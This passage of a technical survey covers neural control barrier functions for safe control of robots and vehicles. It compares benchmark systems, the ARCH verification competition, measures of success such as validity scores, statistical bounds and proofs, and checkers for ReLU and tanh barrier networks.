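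None of these systems has an input, so success on them is no evidence that a method can choose one. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested their method on 13 systems, all without an input, and it succeeded every time. Vertovec and colleagues used six systems. Four have no free input, and the other two were added to test the part of the CBF condition that involves the input.

### Textbook control problems

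The double integrator is the simplest system in which safety depends on planning ahead. A trolley on a rail has position x and speed v, and the controller sets its acceleration:

x′ = v, v′ = u, with |u| ≤ a.

Suppose there is a wall at distance d in front of the trolley. As with the fast car near a wall, the barrier has to combine distance and speed. Distance alone, h = d, does not work because its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the input. Under full braking, with deceleration a, the trolley needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so a state with v > 0 is safe exactly when v ≤ √(2ad). Few systems have such a simple exact safe set, so this one is useful for measuring how much of the true safe set a learned barrier recovers.

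The unicycle has a similar delay because its controller changes the heading, which then changes the position. An obstacle adds a choice between passing on the left and on the right, and near the dividing line a small change in the state can reverse the best steering direction. Some versions remove that choice. In one used by Vertovec and colleagues, an aircraft flies at constant speed around a round obstacle and a fixed formula sets its turning rate, so the system has no control input to choose, like Darboux. Other work lets the controller steer the same aircraft.

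In the cart-pole problem, a single horizontal force moves a cart with a pole hinged on top, but studies set quite different tasks for this system. Vertovec and colleagues allow a force of up to 10 newtons and require only that the cart stay within 2 metres of the centre. Their domain ends when the pole leans by 30 degrees, but the safe set adds no tighter limit on the angle, so the pole does not have to stay upright. In Kushwaha and Biron's example, the barriers keep the cart on its track and the pole upright. The competition version is stricter still and requires the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular speed all to lie within 0.001 of zero between 8 and 10 seconds after the start.

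### Vehicles and networks

For spacecraft docking, engineers describe the motion of one craft relative to another with the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, which are linear. In the plane, with n the rate at which the target orbits and m the mass of the approaching craft, they are

x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′ + u₁/m, y″ = −2nx′ + u₂/m.

A third direction of motion raises the number of state variables from four to six. The safety rule makes the problem hard. In the competition version, the speed may not exceed 0.2 + 2nr, where r is the distance to the target, so the craft must slow down as it approaches. No tool has solved this version, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear rule. The starting set probably contributes, because at the corner nearest the target the craft may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. The tool JuliaReach did prove safety when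 the range of starting velocities was half as wide.

A planar quadrotor is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. It has six state variables (two for position, one for tilt, and their rates of change) and two inputs, the total thrust and the turning torque. The rotors push only along the drone's axis, so it has to tilt before it can move sideways. The torque changes the tilt rate, which changes the tilt, then the sideways speed, and finally the position. A barrier for an obstacle has to account for this whole chain.

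The full quadrotor has twelve state variables, but the competition requires only that the drone's altitude settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds, with no limit on its tilt or horizontal position.

Network models consist of many small units with connections between them. In a traffic model, each variable may be the density of cars on one stretch of road, which rises with the inflow and falls with the outflow. In the Kuramoto model of N oscillators, each phase θᵢ moves at its own natural speed ωᵢ and is pulled towards the others:

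θᵢ′ = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ).

Population models such as the Lotka–Volterra equations multiply each species' population by a growth rate that depends on the other species. A researcher can make any of these systems larger by adding units, without new physics. In a small example, Kranzlmüller and colleagues attach one to four pendulums to one additional variable, giving systems of dimension 3, 5, 7 and 9.

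Large networks can also have structure that makes them easier than their size suggests. A system is *monotone* if a trajectory that starts at least as high as another in every variable stays at least as high in every variable. The trajectories from the lowest and highest corners of a box then bound every trajectory that starts inside it. Some traffic models are monotone. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses monotonicity to certify safety with neural networks. Success on a monotone network would not carry over to a drone with the same number of variables, because rotating bodies are generally not monotone.

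### The ARCH competition

ARCH (Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems) is a workshop with an annual "friendly competition" between verification tools. Its category for neural-network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026. The organisers publish the equations, the trained controllers and the sets, and run all tools on the same hardware. In 2023, three tools tried ten problems, as described in *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023). The 2026 edition had twelve problems and four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach).

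| Problem | State variables | Requirement | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | keep a safe gap for 5 s | proved by all four tools |
| TORA (cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight) | 4 | stay in a box for 20 s, or reach a target within 5 s | proved |
| Unicycle | 4 | reach a target within 10 s | proved |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 3, plus the last advisory | avoid a near-collision for 10 steps | holds or fails depending on the initial descent rate |
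| Single pendulum | 2 | keep the angle between 0 and 1 rad from 0.5 to 1 s | proved by three tools, refuted by immrax |
| Double pendulum | 4 | stay in a box for up to 1 s | one controller proved safe, the other refuted |
| Airplane | 12 | stay within bounds for 2 s | refuted |
| Attitude control | 6 | avoid a box for 3 s | proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | reach and hold an altitude within 5 s | proved by two tools |
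| Spacecraft docking | 4 | obey the speed limit for 40 s | open |
| Navigation | 4 | avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | settle near zero from 8 to 10 s | proved only for a smaller starting set |

Some of these results cover only a small part of the original starting set. CORA's proof for the cart-pole covers a box 40 per cent as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, or 2.6 per cent of the volume. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor problem as posed, but it succeeded when the starting ranges of six variables were cut to a hundredth of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

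The competition also differs from the case studies of learned barriers in that its controllers are fixed and the tools compute which states the closed loop can reach within the time limit, instead of looking for a barrier. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons. For research on barriers, the competition is mainly useful as a source of exactly specified closed loops, including some known to be unsafe, which a sound method must reject.

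### Safe-Control-Gym and the alternatives

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator, and the best-known one for safety research was Safety Gym, which OpenAI released to study how an agent can explore without breaking constraints. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, uses the MuJoCo physics engine. Kushwaha and Biron prefer Safe-Control-Gym for methods based on barriers. It offers a cart-pole and quadrotors that move in one, two or three dimensions, and its tasks are holding a position and following a path.

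Their main reason is that computing a Lie derivative requires the system's equations, which Safe-Control-Gym provides in symbolic form and MuJoCo keeps inside the engine. Access to the equations matters because most methods that learn a barrier and a controller together assume full knowledge of the system, as *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* notes. Safe-Control-Gym also lets researchers set limits on states and inputs and add disturbances to the parameters, the state or the measurements, and it includes standard controllers for comparison. According to Kushwaha and Biron, plain MuJoCo has no built-in equivalent for any of these features.

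The argument is convincing for barrier methods, but the simulation runs in another physics engine, PyBullet, so a barrier that is valid for the symbolic equations is valid for the simulated machine only as far as the two agree. Few researchers seem to have adopted the suite so far. Of the 16 methods Kushwaha and Biron list that combine barriers with functions that prove stability, only one was tested on Safe-Control-Gym. They find that numerical results across the work they review generally can't be compared directly, because the systems, constraints and measures of success all differ.

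### When the same name hides different problems

The polynomial system shows how far two set-ups can drift apart. Both papers in the table below use the equations

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ − x₂ + x₁³/3.

| | Kranzlmüller and colleagues | Vertovec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | x₁ from −3.5 to 2, x₂ from −2 to 1 | x₁ from −3 to 2.5, x₂ from −2 to 1 |
| Starting states | x₁ from 1 to 2, x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5 | none specified |
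| Unsafe states | a square of side 0.8 around (−1, −1) | a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1), and an L-shaped obstacle |
| Where the derivative condition applies | on the barrier | on the barrier and everywhere inside it |
| Hidden neurons | 8 | at least 128 |
| Reported time | training and proof together | proof only |

Vertovec and colleagues' problem is harder in that it has more awkward obstacles and a more demanding derivative condition. It is easier in that the barrier doesn't have to enclose a starting set, so even a barrier around a tiny region would pass their check. A fair comparison would therefore need the size of the certified set as well as the time.

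The competition fixes the equations, network and starting set, but tools still produced opposite results on the single pendulum. Three tools modelled the controller as the problem specifies, reading the state every 0.05 seconds and holding its output in between, and proved that the pendulum meets the requirement. immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, so it analysed that version and found a violation. From the highest starting angle and speed, the pendulum is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed loops. The starting set has also changed between editions, from initial angles of up to 1.2 radians in 2023 to 1.175 in 2026.

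Input limits change a problem just as much. For the double integrator, doubling the maximum braking force halves the stopping distance at every speed, so one learned barrier could certify a larger set than another merely because its version of the system allows more braking force. The pendulum of Zhao and colleagues has no input limit, and at small angles gravity accelerates it about five times as strongly as it does the competition's pendulum.

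Results also depend on the network being checked, even when everything else is equal. The competition's navigation problem has two controllers with the same architecture, one trained in the standard way and one trained on whole sets of states to make it robust. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Activation functions similarly complicate comparisons between barrier methods. Vertovec and colleagues use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and consider a direct comparison with methods for ReLU networks meaningless. They instead compared their checker with the SMT solver dReal on the same trained networks.

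## What counts as success, from zero training loss to proof

Two studies can use the same system, sets and input limits but define success differently. Some researchers stop when the training loss reaches zero, many count collisions in simulated runs, and fewer prove that the barrier conditions hold everywhere. The table orders the common criteria by what they establish.

| Criterion | What researchers measure | What follows | What stays open |
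|---|---|---|---|
| Zero training loss | violations at the training states | the conditions hold there, within the tolerances | all other states |
| Barrier condition at sampled states | share of fresh states that pass | violations are rare or common | whether trajectories reach them |
| No collision in simulated runs | collisions | those runs were safe | other starts, longer runs |
| Statistical bound | failures in N independent runs | an upper limit on the failure rate | any particular start, changed conditions |
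| Proof | the conditions at every state in a region | the modelled system stays in the safe set | the set's size, the model's accuracy |

The order is only approximate. A simulated run tests the controller and the barrier together, whereas a check at sampled states tests the barrier alone, so a barrier can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Checks at individual states

Zero training loss was not enough for the first car barrier of Zhao and colleagues. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) warn that a barrier with zero loss may violate the derivative condition almost everywhere between the training points. That is the extreme case, since a small, smooth network cannot change very fast between closely spaced points. But they did find violations when they tested a pendulum barrier on a denser set of states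 than they had trained it on.

The next step is to count how many fresh states pass. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) turns this count into a *validity score*. The paper aims to get a barrier from ordinary reinforcement learning without access to the system's equations, a setting in which a proof is impossible. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in a safe state and 0 for entering an unsafe one, which ends the episode. Each later reward counts for 1% less than the one before. An agent that can stay safe forever collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, while an agent that is bound to fail collects at most 100(1 − 0.99ᵏ), where k is the largest number of steps it can stay safe. Let V be the highest total reward available from a state. Then h = V − 50 is a candidate barrier, and it is negative wherever failure is unavoidable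 within 68 steps.

Every state with h < 0 passes. A state with h ≥ 0 passes if it is not unsafe and some input keeps h at 90% or more of its current value after the next step. The validity score is the share of sampled states that pass, and *coverage* is the share with h ≥ 0. On the cart-pole, an agent with a plain network lasted 493 of 500 steps on average, but the barrier taken from that network had a validity of only 48%. Tan and colleagues then restricted the network's output to the possible range of 0 to 100 and added unsafe states to the training data, which raised validity to nearly 100%. When they used the improved barrier to filter random inputs for 100 episodes, some episodes still ended in failure. They therefore call the score a statistical argument for safety, not a proof.

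The score averages over the whole state space, which causes two problems. A barrier that classifies no state as safe passes everywhere, so Tan and colleagues also report coverage, which they found tended to fall as validity rose. The average also hides violations at the boundary of the safe set, where they matter most. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 states, the boundary of a typical safe set passes through a few thousand of the million cells, so a barrier could have the wrong derivative along its entire boundary and still score above 99%.

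A year earlier, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, had measured violations on the boundary itself. An *almost-barrier* separates the safe states from the unsafe ones, but it may break the derivative condition on a share ε of the boundary's area. They relaxed the condition because a standard certificate gives an all-or-nothing answer, and standard methods usually find no certificate for cars with sliding tyres. With an almost-barrier, engineers learn where the condition fails and can alert a human driver whenever the car could reach one of those places within, say, 50 time steps.

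Qin and colleagues certified 99.05% of the boundary for a simple car model, 86.4% for a model with sideways slip, and 91.14% in the racing simulator TORCS. The two harder cases took 440 and 587 rounds of retraining on violating states. Even the certified parts are not proven safe, because Qin and colleagues estimated the cars' motion from samples. Also, in the two harder cases, their barrier depends only on the car's distance and angle from the centre line, and they filled in the other state variables from the nearest recorded trajectory.

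Qin and colleagues state that an almost-barrier no longer implies safety. The value ε is also not a probability of failure, because the closed loop could steer every trajectory towards the uncertified 1% of the boundary, where all of them may escape, or towards the middle of the road, where none will.

Both measures date from when proofs were harder to get. According to Wang and colleagues, SMT solvers could handle simple networks of around 20 neurons, whereas the barrier of Qin and colleagues had 256. Vertovec and colleagues have since used linear bound propagation to verify networks of over a hundred neurons. But sampling is still the only option for systems with unknown equations.

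### Simulated runs and the zero-failure bound

A simulated run directly tests whether the machine hits something, but a car still counts as safe if it is speeding towards a wall when the run ends. Many runs without a collision can support a claim about the failure rate.

Suppose that each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing N clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ᴺ. Statisticians reject any value of p for which this chance is below 5%, and the largest value that survives is

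1 − 0.05^(1/N).

After N runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/N, so it is also called the "rule of three". For N = 1,000 the bound is about 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 runs would produce three failures on average. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies the rule to object detection with laser sensors. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of failure-free runs needed for a chosen bound: 29 for a failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

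If some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives the corresponding bound. One failure in 1,000 runs raises the bound from 0.30% to about 0.47%. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this formula to decide whether to accept a controller whose inner workings the buyer cannot inspect.

All these bounds assume that the test runs are independent and that their starting states, obstacles and disturbances come from the same distribution as in operation. For this reason, GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a freshly drawn state before every episode. A thousand time steps from a single run do not count as a thousand runs. The bound also fails if an engineer tests ten barriers, keeps the one with the fewest collisions and computes the bound from the same runs, because that barrier may have done best by chance.

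Statistical bounds can apply to states as well as runs. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) uses *conformal prediction*, measuring how badly a neural CBF violates its conditions at held-out states and taking a high quantile of these violations as a safety margin. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability, which makes it more rigorous than a raw validity score, but it still allows for exceptional states, and those may lie on the boundary.

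### Proof, and the size of what it covers

A proof covers every state in the region, including those that nobody sampled. But it applies to the mathematical model, which for a safety filter usually assumes that the input changes continuously. Wang and colleagues point out that a digital controller updates its input only at intervals, which limits the guarantee in practice.

A valid barrier can also enclose too small a set to be useful. For the system x′ = x + u from the first section, with |u| ≤ ½, h = 0.0001 − x² is just as valid as h = ¼ − x². But it encloses only |x| ≤ 0.01, so a filter based on it would hardly let the state move.

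Researchers therefore need to measure both the size of the claimed safe set and its errors. *Safe volume* is the share of the domain that the barrier classifies as safe. The *false-safe rate* is the share of those states from which a simulated run violates the constraint. The *false-unsafe rate* is the share of the states it classifies as unsafe from which a run stays safe, so it measures excess caution. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) reports both rates for 15 systems, along with an *effective safe volume*, the safe volume multiplied by one minus the false-safe rate.

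For a small example, suppose an engineer draws 1,000 states evenly from the domain and simulates the same controller from each of them. Of these runs, 482 stay safe and 518 do not. The engineer then compares four barriers:

| Barrier | States called safe | Failures among them | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Effective safe volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 400 | 8 | 2% | 90/600 = 15% | 39.2% |
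| Very cautious | 50 | 0 | 0% | 432/950 = 45% | 5% |
| Calls nothing safe | 0 | – | undefined | 48.2% | 0% |
| Calls everything safe | 1,000 | 518 | 51.8% | undefined | 48.2% |

Readers cannot judge a barrier from a study that reports only one of the figures in this table, because a single figure can mislead badly. The very cautious barrier has the best false-safe rate but is of little use, while the barrier that calls everything safe has the largest effective safe volume but is worthless as a warning. All the figures also depend on runs of finite length, so a false-safe rate of zero does not prove safety.

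Wang and colleagues tried to get both a proof and a large safe set. Their pendulum may swing up to 150 degrees from upright at up to 4 radians per second, and the motor's torque is limited to 12 units. Besides penalising violations, the training loss pushes h towards the solution of an equation from reachability analysis, whose safe set is as large as the input limits allow. Every 20 passes through the data, a *branch-and-bound* verifier checks the conditions by splitting boxes of states, as iSAT3 does. The centre of any box that still fails at the minimum size is added to the training data.

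A network with 36 hidden neurons passed after 240 passes through the data. Wang and colleagues compared it with barriers from other methods by testing the derivative condition at a million grid points:

| Method | Total time (s) | Violating points per million | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-bound training | 1,214 | 0 | yes |
| Grid-based reachability, spacing 0.2 | 5 | 19,000 | no |
| Grid-based reachability, spacing 0.05 | 104 | 64 | no |
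| NeuralCLBF, trained without a verifier | 585 | 13 | no |
| Same loss, with an SMT solver as verifier | 5,312 | 7,742 | no, stopped after 100 rounds |

NeuralCLBF, an earlier method for training neural barriers, would have a validity above 99.99% by this count, but it still has no certificate. For the verified result, the verifier needs bounds on the pendulum's equations as well as on the network. Wang and colleagues allow these to come from either Taylor expansions with error bounds or sampling, but the result is a strict proof only if the bounds are rigorous.

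Grid-based reachability with the finer spacing produced the largest safe set. The set from branch-and-bound training was somewhat smaller, which Wang and colleagues expected, partly because they had built a safety margin into the loss. The set from NeuralCLBF was clearly smaller than both. They plot the three sets but do not give their areas.

The comparison slightly favors the new method. NeuralCLBF needs an initial guess of the safe set, and Wang and colleagues gave it a disc covering only about 42% of the permitted region. The test would also have been harder with a weaker motor. The pendulum's motor has more than twice the torque needed to hold the pendulum at any angle. Braking from top speed near the limit takes only about 0.3 radians, so by a rough calculation about 98% of the permitted region is truly safe.

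### Whether the machine still does its job

A car that stays parked avoids every obstacle but never reaches its goal, so efficacy has to be measured separately from safety. The car in Zhao and colleagues' study, for example, was provably safe but tracked its line poorly. Measures of efficacy include the share of runs that reach the goal, the distance from a desired path, and how often and how strongly the safety filter changes the proposed input. Intervention rates are harder to compare between studies because even a filter with a poor barrier rarely has to correct a cautious controller.

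GS and colleagues combine safety and efficacy in one measure. A run fails if it either misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so a controller cannot pass by ending every episode immediately. The combined measure is sensible for deciding whether to accept a controller, but finding out what went wrong still requires separate figures for safety and efficacy.

A safety filter can also slow learning. Wang and colleagues trained an agent to steer a point robot past an obstacle, with and without a learned barrier as a filter. The agent hit the obstacle in several training runs without the filter and in none with it. The filtered agent earned more reward at first, but it improved more slowly and ended with less reward. They blame the barrier's safe set, which was smaller than necessary and kept the agent away from some good routes.

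Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, report both safety and efficacy. They train a neural CBF on a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The resulting filter changes the machine's behaviour and can lead it into states that the recordings do not cover, where the barrier's values are unreliable. Tabbara and Sibai therefore add a loss term that lowers h at states reached by randomly chosen inputs, so that the filter also steers away from unfamiliar states. They call the result a conservative CBF.

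In one task, a robot must reach a goal past a round obstacle using only an image from above. Two of the controllers learned by imitating recorded trajectories, one using all of them and the other using only the safe ones. The table below shows the average results for these two controllers, with 50 runs each. A run counts in both columns if the robot hits the obstacle and still reaches the goal.

| Filter | Reached the goal | Collided |
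|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 29% |
| Ordinary neural CBF | 73% | 11% |
| Conservative CBF | 90% | 0% |
| iDBF (an earlier method that avoids unfamiliar states) | 97% | 12% |

Tabbara and Sibai's overall averages are less favourable, with 79.3% of runs reaching the goal and 1.3% colliding under the conservative CBF. These averages include a third controller for which they report no unfiltered result, so they can't be compared with the 95% for no filter. If the runs were independent, zero collisions in 100 runs give an upper bound of 3% on the collision rate. When the robot had direct access to its position, neither the ordinary nor the conservative CBF had any collisions in 500 runs with each controller, so the extra term made no difference to safety in this easier task.

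Tabbara and Sibai also tested two simulated robots, a swimmer and a hopper, that must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. A controller counts as safe if its normalised cost for speeding stays below 1, which allows some violations. For the swimmer, the average cost over five controllers was 1.49 without a filter. Adding the ordinary neural CBF as a filter raised it to 2.34. The conservative CBF lowered the cost to 0.59, while the reward fell only from 0.32 to 0.30. For the hopper, it lowered the cost from 0.74 to 0.31 and the reward from 0.29 to 0.28. One of the five controllers still exceeded the limit on each robot. FISOR, a method that learns a safe controller directly from the recordings, had an even lower cost on the swimmer, 0.01, but its reward was −0.08. Tabbara and Sibai say their approach offers no formal guarantee.

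*BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, 2026) uses no filter at run time. Its controller is a transformer that chooses each input based on the last 12 observations. During training, an optimiser looks six steps ahead and computes corrected inputs that satisfy a learned barrier's condition, and the transformer learns to imitate them. Nothing checks the condition after training, so the evidence for safety consists of simulated runs.

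The main alternative is model predictive control (MPC), which uses the system's equations to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Chauhan and Garg also tested CoBL-Diffusion, which generates whole trajectories and corrects them with a barrier specified in advance.

| System | Method | No collision | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | BarrierFormer | 100% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
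| | MPC | 99.0% | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| Dubins car | BarrierFormer | 97.9% | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| | MPC | 97.9% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| Crazyflie drone | BarrierFormer | 94.8% | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| | MPC | 93.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| | CoBL-Diffusion | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |

CoBL-Diffusion would rank first on the drone if success meant only avoiding collisions, but it never reached the goal. BarrierFormer and MPC perform similarly on all three systems. BarrierFormer's clear advantage is speed, at about 5 microseconds per step compared with 3 to 9 milliseconds for MPC.

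Each percentage comes from 96 episodes, three random seeds in each of 32 environments. On the drone, BarrierFormer collided in five episodes and MPC in six, which is not a meaningful difference. Five collisions in 96 independent episodes are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11%. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per method, and smaller differences at these rates would take more.

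Chauhan and Garg trained the double integrator and the car with 0.5 obstacles per unit of area, then also tested them at densities of 0.75 and 1. Safety rates generally fell as the density rose. A bound computed from the original 96 episodes would not have covered these more crowded environments.

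## How learned barriers are checked, and what the check costs

A program that checks a barrier takes the trained network, the system's equations, and the starting and unsafe sets. It may return a proof that the barrier conditions hold at every state, a state where one of them fails, or no decision. The first studies of neural barriers used general-purpose SMT solvers, which accept almost any formula but slow down sharply as the network grows. Newer checkers are faster because they use the network's structure.

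### SMT solvers

To check a learned barrier, engineers give an SMT solver the negation of the barrier conditions, a formula that is true only at a state that violates one of them. dReal, like iSAT3 in the study by Zhao and colleagues, searches for such a state by splitting boxes of states into smaller ones. On each box, it uses interval arithmetic to compute a range for each neuron's output, then uses those ranges to compute ranges for the barrier and its Lie derivative.

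Interval arithmetic treats every quantity as if it could vary independently of the others, so the ranges are often far too wide. Take a network with two neurons,

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between 0 and 1.

The true output y is always 1, because both neurons pass their inputs on unchanged and x cancels. But the first neuron ranges from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic gives an output anywhere between 0 and 2. To show that y is at least 0.9, the solver has to cut the interval for x into at least ten pieces. With n state variables, the same precision along every axis takes 10ⁿ boxes.

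Larger networks make this worse because each neuron adds up the weighted widths of its inputs' ranges. If every neuron in a layer adds 64 inputs with weights of ±0.25, the ranges become 16 times wider in that layer. The solver may then need boxes 16 times narrower in each direction, which means 256 times as many boxes in two dimensions.

In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) timed dReal on barriers for the Darboux system. It took 0.36 seconds with 20 hidden neurons and 1.27 seconds with 32, but did not finish within three hours with 64. Z3, a solver that can treat polynomial formulas exactly, finished only one of their 14 Darboux barriers within three hours. dReal also did not finish within three hours on a network with eight neurons for the eight-variable hi-ord system. The difficulty came from the network rather than the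 system, because a plane is already a valid barrier for that system.

dReal can return two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that no violating state exists, which is a proof. "δ-satisfiable" means only that a violation appears once the formula is loosened by a small tolerance δ. Suppose that the Lie derivative of B has to be negative on the barrier and that its highest value there is −0.0005. With δ = 0.001, dReal may answer "δ-satisfiable" even though the barrier is valid. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, therefore count this answer as undecided.

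### ReLU networks, piece by piece

A ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network is a linear function of the state. A ReLU barrier therefore divides the state space into flat-sided pieces and is linear on each. For example, the function h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| needs four neurons and has four pieces, one for each quadrant.

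On a single piece, the gradient of h is a constant vector w, so the Lie derivative is w·f(x) and the checker has only the system's equations left to analyse. To prove that the safe set is invariant, the checker needs to examine only the pieces that contain states with h = 0. A network with 1,024 neurons has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, but Zhang and colleagues found only 548 where h = 0 in one such barrier for the Darboux system.

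One method for checking a learned barrier function h first cuts the state space into boxes and computes bounds on h in each. It keeps the boxes where h might be zero and lists the neurons that might switch between active and inactive inside them. Linear programs then determine which combinations of active and inactive neurons occur where h is zero. Finally, an optimiser searches each piece, and each join between pieces, for a violation.

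| Hidden neurons (Darboux) | Pieces at the zero level | Exact ReLU method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 0.43 s | 0.36 s |
| 32 | 20 | 0.27 s | 1.27 s |
| 64 | 47 | 2.02 s | over 3 h |
| 1,024 | 548 | 108 s | over 3 h |
| 512 in each of two layers | 1,150 | 620 s | over 3 h |

Finding the pieces usually takes most of the time. For an aircraft with three state variables and a network with two layers of 64 neurons, the check took 3.3 hours, and the search for violations took only 18 seconds of that.

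At the joins, h has no slope. The joins make up a vanishing share of all states, but a checker that ignores them can accept an invalid barrier. Zhang and colleagues give an example with an unlimited input:

x₁′ = x₁ + u, x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂, with h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|.

The safe set is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin. Inside each quadrant, a large enough input in the right direction makes h rise fast enough, so each of the four pieces of h passes the check. But at the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, x₂ grows at a rate of 5 whatever the input, and the state leaves the diamond. For h to rise, u must be above about 5 just to the left of the corner and below about −5 just to the right, and no input satisfies both conditions.

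At each join, the 2023 method looks for an allowed input that moves the state into an adjoining piece without decreasing h. If n pieces meet at a point, the method may have to examine up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of them.

Ren and colleagues proved a simpler condition for a closed loop with a fixed controller. The safe set is invariant exactly when w·f(x) ≥ 0 at the zero level on every piece, including the piece's edges, so the joins need no separate check. The condition excludes pieces that the zero level touches only at a corner or a similarly thin edge. A continuous controller could not satisfy this condition on the diamond, because its output would have to be at least 5 and at most −5 at the same corner.

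Ren and colleagues also criticise some earlier checkers for assuming that the slope of a ReLU neuron is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and then applying a theorem that requires a smooth barrier. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these checkers, which computes formulas that bound the Lie derivative over whole regions. They are right that the theorem does not apply to ReLU barriers, but this may not affect many results. If the bounds cover the slope on every piece and the controller is fixed and continuous, a barrier that passes the earlier check also meets Ren and colleagues' condition.

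### Searching along the zero level

Two of the researchers behind the 2023 method later greatly reduced the computation needed to find the pieces. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) starts with a line from an unsafe state to a starting state. Since h changes sign along the line, at least one piece on it contains a state with h = 0. From that piece, the search switches one neuron at a time and solves a small linear program to test whether the neighbouring piece also contains such a state. The search spreads outwards until it finds no new pieces, so it does not have to cover the rest of the state space.

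SEEV also runs quick tests before slower ones. For example, if h rises at a join without any input, u = 0 is good enough and the program can skip the harder optimisation.

For a Darboux network with two layers of 512 neurons, SEEV took 3.3 seconds and the 2023 method took 631. For a hi-ord network with four layers of 16 neurons, SEEV took 22 seconds, while the 2023 method did not finish in three hours. The gain was smaller for a spacecraft with six state variables, where SEEV took 60 seconds and the 2023 method took 299. The Darboux network had only 15 pieces at the zero level, compared with 1,150 for a network of the same size in the 2023 study, so the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how long a check takes.

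### Refuting a barrier

The 2023 method could verify a barrier but not refute one. Its exact condition for the inside of a piece excludes the edges, which requires strict inequalities. Standard optimisers cannot handle these, so in practice the method tests a somewhat stronger condition, which a valid barrier can fail.

Ren and colleagues describe their method as the first that can also refute ReLU barriers. Like SEEV, it finds one piece on a line between a starting state and an unsafe one, then moves from each piece to its neighbours. On each piece, an optimiser searches for the lowest value of w·f(x) at the zero level, and a single negative value refutes the barrier. The optimiser always finds the lowest value for linear systems but may miss it for nonlinear ones, so dReal must then confirm that no negative value exists. The 2023 method has no such confirmation step, so its positive results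 on nonlinear systems are proofs only if the optimiser found the true minimum every time.

They tested 24 barriers on four systems:

| System | Dimension | Verified | Refuted | Verified by the 2023 method | Longest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 13 min |
| Complex | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 h |
| Linear4d | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6.3 h |
| Decay | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8.6 h |

The 2023 method left 19 of the barriers undecided because its test was inconclusive or it ran out of memory. Twelve of these were valid and seven were not, so an undecided result was little evidence against a barrier.

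The method is still slow, even on small networks. Checking a network with 24 neurons took 8.6 hours, and all but 13 seconds went into finding its 7,728 pieces. Ren and colleagues compared their running times only with those of the 2023 method, so it is unclear whether their search is faster than SEEV's.

### Linear bounds

These exact methods all depend on ReLU being piecewise linear. Vertovec and colleagues also wanted a checker for smooth activation functions, because tanh consistently gave them the largest safe sets. They use linear bound propagation, which bounds each neuron's output above and below by linear functions of the state instead of by a fixed range.

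Unlike intervals, these bounds show how each quantity depends on the state. In the two-neuron example, the lower and upper bounds are both (x + 1) − x = 1, so one region is enough. The bounds are looser where an activation function bends. For a ReLU neuron whose input x runs from −1 to 1, the best upper line is (x + 1)/2, which is ½ too high at x = 0. Splitting the region at zero removes the error. A tanh neuron is curved everywhere, so some error always remains, but it shrinks quickly as the regions get smaller.

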